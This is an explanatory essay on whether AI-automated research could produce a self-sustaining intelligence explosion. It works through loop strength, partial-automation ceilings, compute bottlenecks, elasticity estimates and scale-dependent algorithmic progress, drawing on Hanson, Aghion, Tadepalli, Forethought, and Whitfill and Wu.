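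Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Despite this promising start, the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained the limited gains by arguing that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

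This amounts to claiming that any single team's loop strength is low. Suppose a laboratory's own AI supplies a tenth of the research effort behind its progress, and the rest of the world supplies nine tenths. A 1% improvement in that AI then raises total effort by only about 0.1%. Even if r were as high as 3, the loop strength would be 0.3, and the loop would multiply the laboratory's long-run growth by only 1.4.

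Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in much the same way. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and that this happened quickly for human brains but not for Engelbart's tools. He and Hanson disagreed about whether AI would be more like the brains or the tools. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

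Hanson's objection is strong against a small team working alone, but it does not apply to the whole field of AI research. If AI systems everywhere do the research and the results spread, much of the "outside" effort in the example also rises with A. Hanson himself expected fast growth, and Yudkowsky cites his prediction that the world economy would come to double every month to every year. Calculating a loop strength therefore requires first deciding whether A is the technology of one company or of the field, because the same r can give a fizzle for the company and an acceleration for the field.

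### Why outside inputs have to stay fixed in the test

Growth in outside inputs, such as chips, can produce an acceleration that looks much like a self-sustaining one, so Cunningham and colleagues also hold these inputs fixed in their test.

The table compares a loop of strength 1.2 on fixed hardware with a loop of strength 0.8 in a laboratory whose computing power doubles every year. As before, β is 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling would take a year on fixed hardware. In the last column, the laboratory stops adding chips after the tenth doubling.

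| Time taken by the | s = 1.2, fixed computing power | s = 0.8, computing power doubles yearly | s = 0.8, no new chips after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 3.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 15th doubling | 1.7 months | 3.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 20th doubling | 0.9 months | 3.2 months | 14 months |

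The weaker loop completes its first ten doublings in 4.5 years, compared with 5.8 for the stronger one, and each doubling is faster than the last. But its doubling time never falls below three months, because the formula r × n / (1 − s) gives a long-run rate of 0.8 × 1 / 0.2, or four doublings a year. When the supply of new chips ends, each doubling starts to take longer again.

New chips account for all of the early acceleration. During the first five doublings, which take 2.8 years, computing power rises sevenfold, which alone would multiply the growth rate by 7^0.8, or about 4.7. But over those doublings, research problems get harder faster than better software adds AI researchers to solve them. Without new chips, this would halve the growth rate. The two effects together make growth 2.4 times as fast as at the start.

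This mistake is easy to make with real forecasts because computing power has been growing even faster than in the example. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster can check for the mistake by rerunning the forecast with computing power fixed at its starting level. If the doubling times lengthen, the forecast depends on a continuing supply of chips, even if AI does all the research.

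The test holds computing power fixed without predicting that it will stay fixed. The laboratory with the weaker loop and more chips was ahead over the first ten doublings, and for many purposes that matters more than the long run. If revenue from better AI pays for the chips, their growth comes partly from the loop, and the condition needs extra terms for investment.

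## Allow for research tasks that AI cannot do

A loop strength calculated for full automation is too high if people still have to do some of the research. AI might write the code and run the experiments, while people choose which experiments to run. Doubling the number of AI systems then doesn't speed up the choosing, so research effort no longer rises in proportion to A.

### The ceiling on partial automation

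How much the human tasks hold research back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, enough automated coding can replace good judgement about experiments. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and the scarce one limits total research output. Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed complements when they modelled automated research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They point out that if σ were above one, researchers would not be necessary, and accumulating machines would produce explosive growth even without further automation.

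Suppose a research project has ten tasks, each assigned to a different researcher and taking a day, and AI then learns to do nine of them instantly. If the tasks run in parallel (σ = 0), the project takes as long as its slowest task, so automating nine saves no time by itself. But the nine researchers can move to the tenth task and help finish it in a tenth of a day, so the laboratory completes projects 10 times as fast. If the tasks run one after another (σ = 0.5), the project takes ten days before automation. Automation removes nine of those days and the extra researchers cut the last one to a tenth, which makes the laboratory 100 times as fast.

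Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves the general rule. With L researchers, and AI able to do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

(This α is unrelated to the exponent on capital in Solow's model.) The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the researchers would achieve alone.

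| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from a model of AI automation in the whole economy. Without an estimate for research, the claim that AI can do 90% of the research is consistent with a ceiling of either 10 or 370.

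Getting near the ceiling also takes a great deal of AI labour. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, research effort doubles when AI labour equals human labour. It rises 11-fold when AI labour is ten times human labour, 55-fold at a hundred times, and 93-fold at a thousand times.

As long as the automated share stays at 90%, even a 100-fold rise in research effort is a one-off gain. Aghion and colleagues show that effort eventually becomes proportional to the number of researchers again, only with a larger multiplier, so the long-run growth rate is what it was before. (The exception is a β of zero, where any permanent rise in effort raises growth permanently.)

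The transition can still be dramatic. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the research staff grows by 3% a year, and unlimited AI labour arrives overnight with a ceiling of 100. The growth rate of technology jumps from 3% to 300% a year, and technology quadruples in the first year. Growth falls to 11% after ten years and 3.9% after fifty. Technology ends up 100 times as high as it would have been without AI.

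### Better AI at the same tasks

AI can also become far better at the research tasks it already does without taking on new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much this is worth to a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The value depends on the share of tasks the machines can do, their productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks, which σ describes.

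If machines account for 20% of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.2%. This calculation works only for small improvements, because large ones change the machines' share of spending. When tasks are complements, the laboratory ends up spending most of its money on the people it still needs as machine work gets cheaper.

Suppose machines can do half the tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines and people are initially equally cost-effective, so each gets half the budget. Making the machines 100 times as cost-effective speeds up research 3.3-fold, and their share of spending falls to 9%. Another 100-fold improvement raises the total speedup to only 3.9-fold, with 1% of spending on machines. The speedup approaches a limit of 4-fold, the same as in the table, although Benjamin Jones fixes the budget in dollars and Tadepalli fixes the number of researchers.

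So it is a mistake to assume that a laboratory's progress rises in proportion to the speed of its AI. An AI system that writes code at one ten-thousandth of a programmer's cost may still speed up research less than fourfold. Finding one more task that AI can do may speed up research more than making it much better at the tasks it already does.

### A human share that keeps shrinking

Partial automation can raise growth for longer if the automated share keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues suppose that each year AI takes over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The same researchers then crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort grows even if nobody hires anyone. With λ at 1,

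long-run growth rate = (n + θ/(1−σ)) / β

where n is the growth rate of the research staff. If β is 3 and the staff grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year without automation. With σ at 0.5, automating just 1% of the remaining tasks each year adds two percentage points to the growth of effort and so triples the growth of technology, to 1%.

How much further automation raises the ceiling depends on the fraction of the remaining human work it removes. Going from 90% to 99% automated raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both cut the human share to a tenth of what it was. Likewise, going from 80% to 90%, then to 95%, then to 97.5% multiplies the ceiling by the same factor each time, because each step halves the human share, although the shrinking percentage-point gains could make automation look as if it is slowing down.

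In this version of the model, automation is driven by factors outside the model, so the extra growth lasts only as long as automation keeps advancing, as with a tool that must keep improving to sustain extra growth.

Aghion and colleagues get a singularity most directly from full automation. Machines replace people in every research task, better technology raises output, and part of that output goes into more machines. Technology then becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below one. They call this a Type II explosion, as opposed to Type I, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date.

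With σ above one, as noted, an explosion needs no further automation at all. Aghion and colleagues also find a singularity without full automation when σ is exactly one, provided that AI does enough of the tasks. In this case the condition is that

(a / human share of production tasks) × (automated share of research tasks / β)

exceeds one, where a is the percentage rise in output from 1% better technology with machines and workers held constant. The first factor is how much the stock of machines eventually grows when technology improves by 1%. The second is how much technology eventually improves when there are 1% more machines. Their product is a loop strength, with the loop running through machines. If AI does half the tasks in both production and research, and β is also one half, the product is 2a, so growth explodes if a is above one half.

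The proof of this result in Aghion and colleagues' published chapter contains an error, which Charles Jones later marked in an annotated copy. He credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, so the result holds. But it is a special case, because if σ is even slightly below one, a fixed set of human tasks eventually stops the explosion.

Aghion and colleagues add a reason why AI might change β itself. Research may be getting harder partly because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. An AI system that could absorb far more knowledge than people can might avoid that burden. But they note that if research gets harder because the easy discoveries are gone, AI would run into the same shortage.

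### Two conditions for a self-sustaining loop

Tadepalli makes automation part of the loop, so the quality of AI determines how many research tasks people still have to do. He objects that the standard research equation lets quantity replace quality. Under that equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

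He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do. The definitions differ from ordinary usage, because an AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable. The computing power in question is what a laboratory uses to run AI researchers, as distinct from what it uses to train models. Both quantities depend on the level of technology:

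human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

AI labour = constant × A^η

The exponent μ is the percentage fall in the human-only share when A rises by 1%, and η is the resulting percentage rise in AI labour from the same hardware.

Suppose A doubles. The laboratory's AI labour rises by a factor of 2^η, and the ceiling on research effort rises by a factor of 2^(μ/(1−σ)). Total effort cannot for long outgrow either, so in the long run it rises by the smaller factor. The growth rate of technology is δ × R^λ / A^β, and its denominator has risen by 2^β. Growth accelerates only if effort raised to the power λ rises by more than that, which gives two conditions:

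efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

Both conditions must hold, and the smaller of the two determines how long-run growth changes. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the usual r > 1 for AI that does all the research.

Strong capability returns cannot make up for weak efficiency returns, because learning new tasks does not create more AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. However many tasks the AI learns to do, total effort cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers in Jones's model.

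Strong efficiency returns cannot make up for weak capability returns either, though the weakness can take a long time to show. In the next table, efficiency returns are 1.5 and capability returns are 0.5. The laboratory starts with 90% of tasks automated and equal amounts of AI and human labour. Its human staff never grows, λ and β are 1, and σ is 0.5.

| A, relative to the start | Human-only share | AI labour per unit of human labour | Research effort per unit of human labour | Growth rate, relative to the start |
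|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 32 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 1,000 | 520 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 32,000 | 2,900 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 million | 9,900 | 0.5 |

Growth more than doubles while the technology improves a hundredfold, when AI labour is scarce but growing quickly. Then the few tasks left to people constrain growth, which falls below its starting rate even though the laboratory has a million times as much AI labour as human labour. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that the slowest-improving activities take up a growing share of an economy.

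### From task lengths to a shrinking human share

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each is automated, but has published only totals. He instead estimates the human share from time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software and research tasks.

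Tadepalli makes the conversion in three steps. He first assumes that a model with a time horizon of eight hours can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. He then needs the share of research work that is in longer tasks, measured in hours of work rather than number of tasks. Finally, he assumes that this share follows a power law, the Pareto distribution, so it is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −k.

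He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the human-only share to 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of its previous value. If people still do 10% of the work, the next doubling leaves 4% and the one after that 1.6%.

The estimate rests on very few tasks. Of the 96 tasks in METR's suite whose lengths come from timing people, only 15 took more than four hours, where the power law starts. The longest took 18.5 hours, so any claim about week-long research tasks is an extrapolation. Starting the power law at one hour gives a k of 0.52, so each doubling would automate only 30% of the remaining work. METR also says its tasks have clearer goals and need less background knowledge than real work. If long research tasks are also vaguer, a longer horizon on METR's suite overstates how many of them AI can take over.

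### Tadepalli's calibration

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Tadepalli avoids this problem by comparing growth rates over the recent past. If efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it, efficiency returns are above one. Capability returns are the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by the product of (1−σ) and the growth rate of research effort.

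The growth rates below are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.86 means multiplying by about 2.4 each year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | four estimates for fixed tasks |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | staff at leading laboratories since late 2022 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR, doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
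| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | the rest comes from more training compute |
| Power-law exponent k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | human completion times |
| σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | models of the wider economy |

Efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. The capability calculation includes only the horizon growth due to software, because the test holds hardware fixed. The human-only share therefore shrinks at 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year. Dividing this rate by 0.39 × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45, using unrounded inputs.

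To allow for uncertainty in the six inputs, Tadepalli drew them all at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both returns were above one in 49% of draws, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Someone who looked at the conditions separately would be more confident than this, since one holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%. The baseline value for capability, 3.45, also looks safer than the median in the draws, 2.01. The median is lower largely because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

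The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

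The sources also disagree most about that rate. An estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models gets half the weight and implies 1.17 a year. The other three estimates, with a sixth of the weight each, concern training and give 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The last counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing. Leaving it out, and keeping the relative weights of the others, would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort, which puts the growth of that effort at the top of Tadepalli's range, would lower them to 0.80. Both choices are defensible and they change the result in opposite directions, so the calibration shows little more than that a self-sustaining loop is compatible with the data.

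Tadepalli also lists his model's limitations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage could stop an acceleration even if both conditions hold. It treats research judgement better than any person's only as an efficiency gain on an existing task, although some forecasts give such judgement a central role. The human-only share shrinks forever without reaching zero, so the model cannot describe full automation. If AI took over the last human task, the ceiling would disappear and only a condition on efficiency would remain.

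### Accelerations that run out

Progress can also speed up temporarily because AI improves only part of a technology. Suppose reaching a given performance takes 50 units of computing power for a model's main training run and 50 for the later stages of training. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the total cost, so it combines the efficiencies of the two stages like this:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

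If AI repeatedly halves the resources needed for the later stages but does nothing for the main run, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, and so on towards 50. Unlimited progress on one of two equal components can therefore at most double A.

Suppose both components improve by 10% a year at first, and AI then starts doubling the efficiency of the later stages every year while the main run continues to improve by 10% a year.

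| Time since the speed-up | Growth rate of A | A, relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1 |
| At once | 40% | 1 |
| 1 year | 31% | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 19% | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 13% | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 10% | 2 |

Overall progress is four times as fast as normal at first and returns to normal within ten years, although the AI-driven component never slows down. As that component's share of the remaining cost shrinks, each further improvement to it has less effect. Someone who tracked only the later stages would report an annual doubling throughout.

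The same thing can happen to a loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the elasticities in their test can change as AI improves, so a loop above the threshold today may fall below it later. They list human labour among the possible bottlenecks because AI agents may never acquire the taste that some parts of research require. But they consider even a temporary acceleration notable, and in the laboratory with efficiency returns of 1.5, the acceleration lasted through a hundredfold improvement in technology.

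### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe another way for progress to run out. They compare AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task on their own, to robots that pick apples cheaply but reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. If m is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach,

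share of improvements left = m × e^(−pP − qQ) + (1−m) × e^(−pP)

where P and Q are the spending on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which they find improvements.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and agents can reach 40 of them but search ten times as fast per dollar as people. The laboratory should start with the agents. Once they have found 33 improvements, 67 remain, and the agents can reach only 7 of those. They still search ten times as fast, but they can find only about a tenth of what remains, so they do no better per dollar than people, and the laboratory should switch back to people. After that, each dollar spent on people finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements as it did before the agents came. The agents have lowered the program's running cost without changing how fast people can lower it further.

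The evidence up to spring 2026 fits this picture fairly well. In one experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, one human contributor's new training method saved 21% of the time, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents can achieve the equivalent of about a week of professional work in one passage, and about a month in another. The estimate is therefore rough, and it may soon be outdated as new models improve.

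Each generation then produces its own one-off gain. A rapid series of releases could make these gains look like smooth, faster growth, and new human discoveries could give the agents more to find. The loop sustains itself only if the gains improve the next agents enough. Cunningham and Shetty's condition is that each doubling of the agents' time horizon must lead to more than one doubling for the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which no one can count in advance.

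Tadepalli objects that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out his efficiency condition. The model still helps in interpreting company reports, because it implies that an agent's gains do not grow in proportion to the number of runs. If an agent saves a laboratory a week of work on its first run, a second run on the same code will not save another week. Multiplying the first result by the number of agents a company could run would badly overstate their contribution.

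## Check whether fixed computing power stops the process

Even if AI can do every research task, a laboratory still has to run experiments on chips to find out which ideas work. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, treats this as the best objection to self-sustaining acceleration driven by software alone. Its author is not convinced by the objection.

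### Three uses of computing power

An AI laboratory uses chips to train the models it releases, to run experiments and to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers. The amount is probably rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

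"Fixed computing power" therefore means different things in different models. The simple condition for full automation, r above one, covers only the chips that run AI researchers and assumes these researchers never run short of experiments. Tadepalli also holds those chips fixed and leaves the other two uses to future research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a laboratory whose computing power for experiments stays constant while its AI labour grows in proportion to its software. Cunningham and colleagues hold all three uses fixed in their test.

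### A thousand times as much labour

Economists usually join two such inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

E is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour from people and AI together, and γ is the weight on experiments. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour replaces experiments. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

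Suppose γ is one half, E, L and R all start at 1, and the laboratory then gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1000), or just under 2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or 266. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting value.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
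| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below one, the ceiling is γ^(−σ/(1−σ)). For σ = 0.5 this is 2, whereas the ceiling for a laboratory with half its tasks automated was 4. The laboratory's ceiling is higher because its researchers can move to the tasks that AI cannot do, while extra AI labour frees no chips for experiments.

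Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the resulting conditions for explosive growth when AI can replace human researchers completely. If σ is above one, the usual condition applies and r must exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r × (1−γ) must exceed one. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, so unlimited AI labour has only a level effect, unless β is below zero, meaning that research gets easier as technology advances. In that case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

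Experiments can be a serious constraint even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weight on experiments at about two thirds. They start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, then adjust for equity pay and non-research staff. If σ is one, this weight cuts the loop strength to a third of r, so r must exceed 3 for the loop to sustain itself.

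A σ just below one, however, may make little difference at first. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 6-fold if σ is 0.833 and 10-fold if σ is one. With a million times the labour, it rises 24-fold and 1,000-fold respectively.

### The spending of four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of companies that buy both inputs. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

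Their method uses relative prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing per researcher, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

computing per researcher = constant × (wage / price of computing)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of computing, computing per researcher rises by a factor of six with a σ of 2.58, but only by a factor of 1.4 with a σ of 0.5.

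They estimated the equation in two versions. In the first, the input is raw computing power, and σ is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, so labour easily replaces computing power. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and σ is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more labour is useless without more experiments.

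The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Over some years, wages stay the same and the price of computing falls to a tenth. A laboratory's staff grows 10-fold, while its computing power for research and the computing power used in its largest training run both grow 10,000-fold. Computing per researcher has risen 1,000-fold in response to a 10-fold change in relative prices. Since 1,000 is 10³, σ is 3.

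The second version counts experiments at the size of the largest training run. The laboratory can run as many of these as before, but each one costs 1,000 times as much, because it needs 10,000 times the computing at a tenth of the price. The staff has grown tenfold, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. A 1,000-fold price increase has produced only a 10-fold reduction, so σ is one third. In both versions the laboratory spends a growing share of its money on computing, which suggests that it replaced people with computing if computing got cheaper, but that it could not do without experiments if they got more expensive.

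Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently. The second never rose above 0.13 in their checks, but it depends heavily on a guess. They had no data series for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing in every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. They warn that this assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant.

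The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may not measure the same things. A wrong ratio would affect σ only if the size of the error changed over the decade.

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's findings as "inconclusive". According to the paper, it remains unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for computing power for experiments.

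### Getting more from the same chips

There is no reliable estimate of σ for AI research, so some sceptics have used estimates from other industries. The research group Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which limits the speedup to about 5-fold in the table. Estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of about 2-fold to 100-fold. Forethought objects that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

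AI research has already seen changes of that size. In the LessWrong comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing has varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. The author accepted this as good evidence against a low σ for raw computing, but thought it was weaker evidence if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments.

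Better algorithms might also let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that past algorithmic gains reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and that future gains could do the same. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again that r exceeds one.

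This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. Suppose instead that a useful test needs 1% of the computing power used in the largest training run. Better algorithms improve the model that the largest run produces but don't make the run smaller, so the laboratory can run the same number of tests as before. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption in their second version. Forethought replies that the assumption implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips and the number of near-frontier experiments fell. Progress apparently did not slow. But the growth of the training runs itself produced much of the measured progress, which weakens the reply.

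Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better. In Karpathy's experiment, about 20 of the agent's 700 changes worked, so a researcher who picked those 20 in advance would have needed only a thirty-fifth of the experiments. That is the most that better selection could add with that list of ideas, and a larger gain would require a better list. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a ceiling of 2 or 5 is too low for AI systems that surpass the best people. Estimates of σ based on headcounts don't capture this effect.

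Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that computing power would therefore constrain an explosion only in its later stages. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective computing power for training would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

The remaining possibility is to run smaller experiments. If a laboratory can predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed multiplier like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the number of experiments only once. To sustain an acceleration this way, AI would have to learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller tests.

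### Improvements that pay off only in large models

Small tests can miss the improvements that matter most. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic changes that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of a gain that an earlier study had estimated: language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern model and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, to measure how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements raised the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Undoing all the changes, and replacing the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) with the older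 LSTM design, raised it by a factor of 7.9. That is less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives an early version of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide computing between a larger model and more training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that size and much less in small models. The remaining improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold.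 The two scale-dependent changes account for more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings in that total, or 88%.

The experiments stop at models with 29 million parameters, far below the size of leading models, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. That figure is also sensitive to how well the older design would have scaled with more careful tuning. The study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out most work on reasoning models. It does show fairly clearly that no single efficiency number applies to models of every size.

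The evidence for relying on small experiments is mixed. Most of the minor improvements help small and large models about equally, so small experiments would find them. Gundlach and colleagues also detected the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing tiny models of several sizes. But a rule published in 2020 for dividing computing power between model size and data put too much into model size, partly because researchers had derived it from small models. Another group published a correction two years later.

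Scale dependence also makes it easy to count hardware growth as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, if training runs keep growing, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models (Transformers that use only part of the network at a time) rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. The 63% rise requires no new discoveries, so using it in a model with fixed hardware wrongly attributes gains from buying more chips to research.

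### Algorithms waiting for hardware

Forecasters usually assume that AI capability C depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training computing power, C = A × T, so that better algorithms can fully make up for missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, the model is too small to benefit from them.

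| A | T | C if C = A × T | C if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With training computing power T fixed at 10, the first tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold, and the next hundredfold improvement adds nothing. Automated research then gives a one-off gain, however fast it goes, because better algorithms stop producing better AI researchers. If T later rises tenfold, to 100, capability rises a hundredfold because the larger model can use algorithms that the smaller one could not. A laboratory's AI capability could therefore stay flat for a while and then jump when new chips arrive.

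Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that fixed hardware would be so restrictive. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were scaling up. Without the chips, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

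The historical record cannot settle this. A gain of just under 100-fold for small models over eleven years would be about 50% a year, so progress at small scale was slower but far from zero. The best-funded laboratories were concentrating on large models during that time, and nobody knows how much faster small models would have improved otherwise.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each improves the software, rather than relying on historical data. They also suggest more tests of whether algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. But a test at frontier scale needs a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

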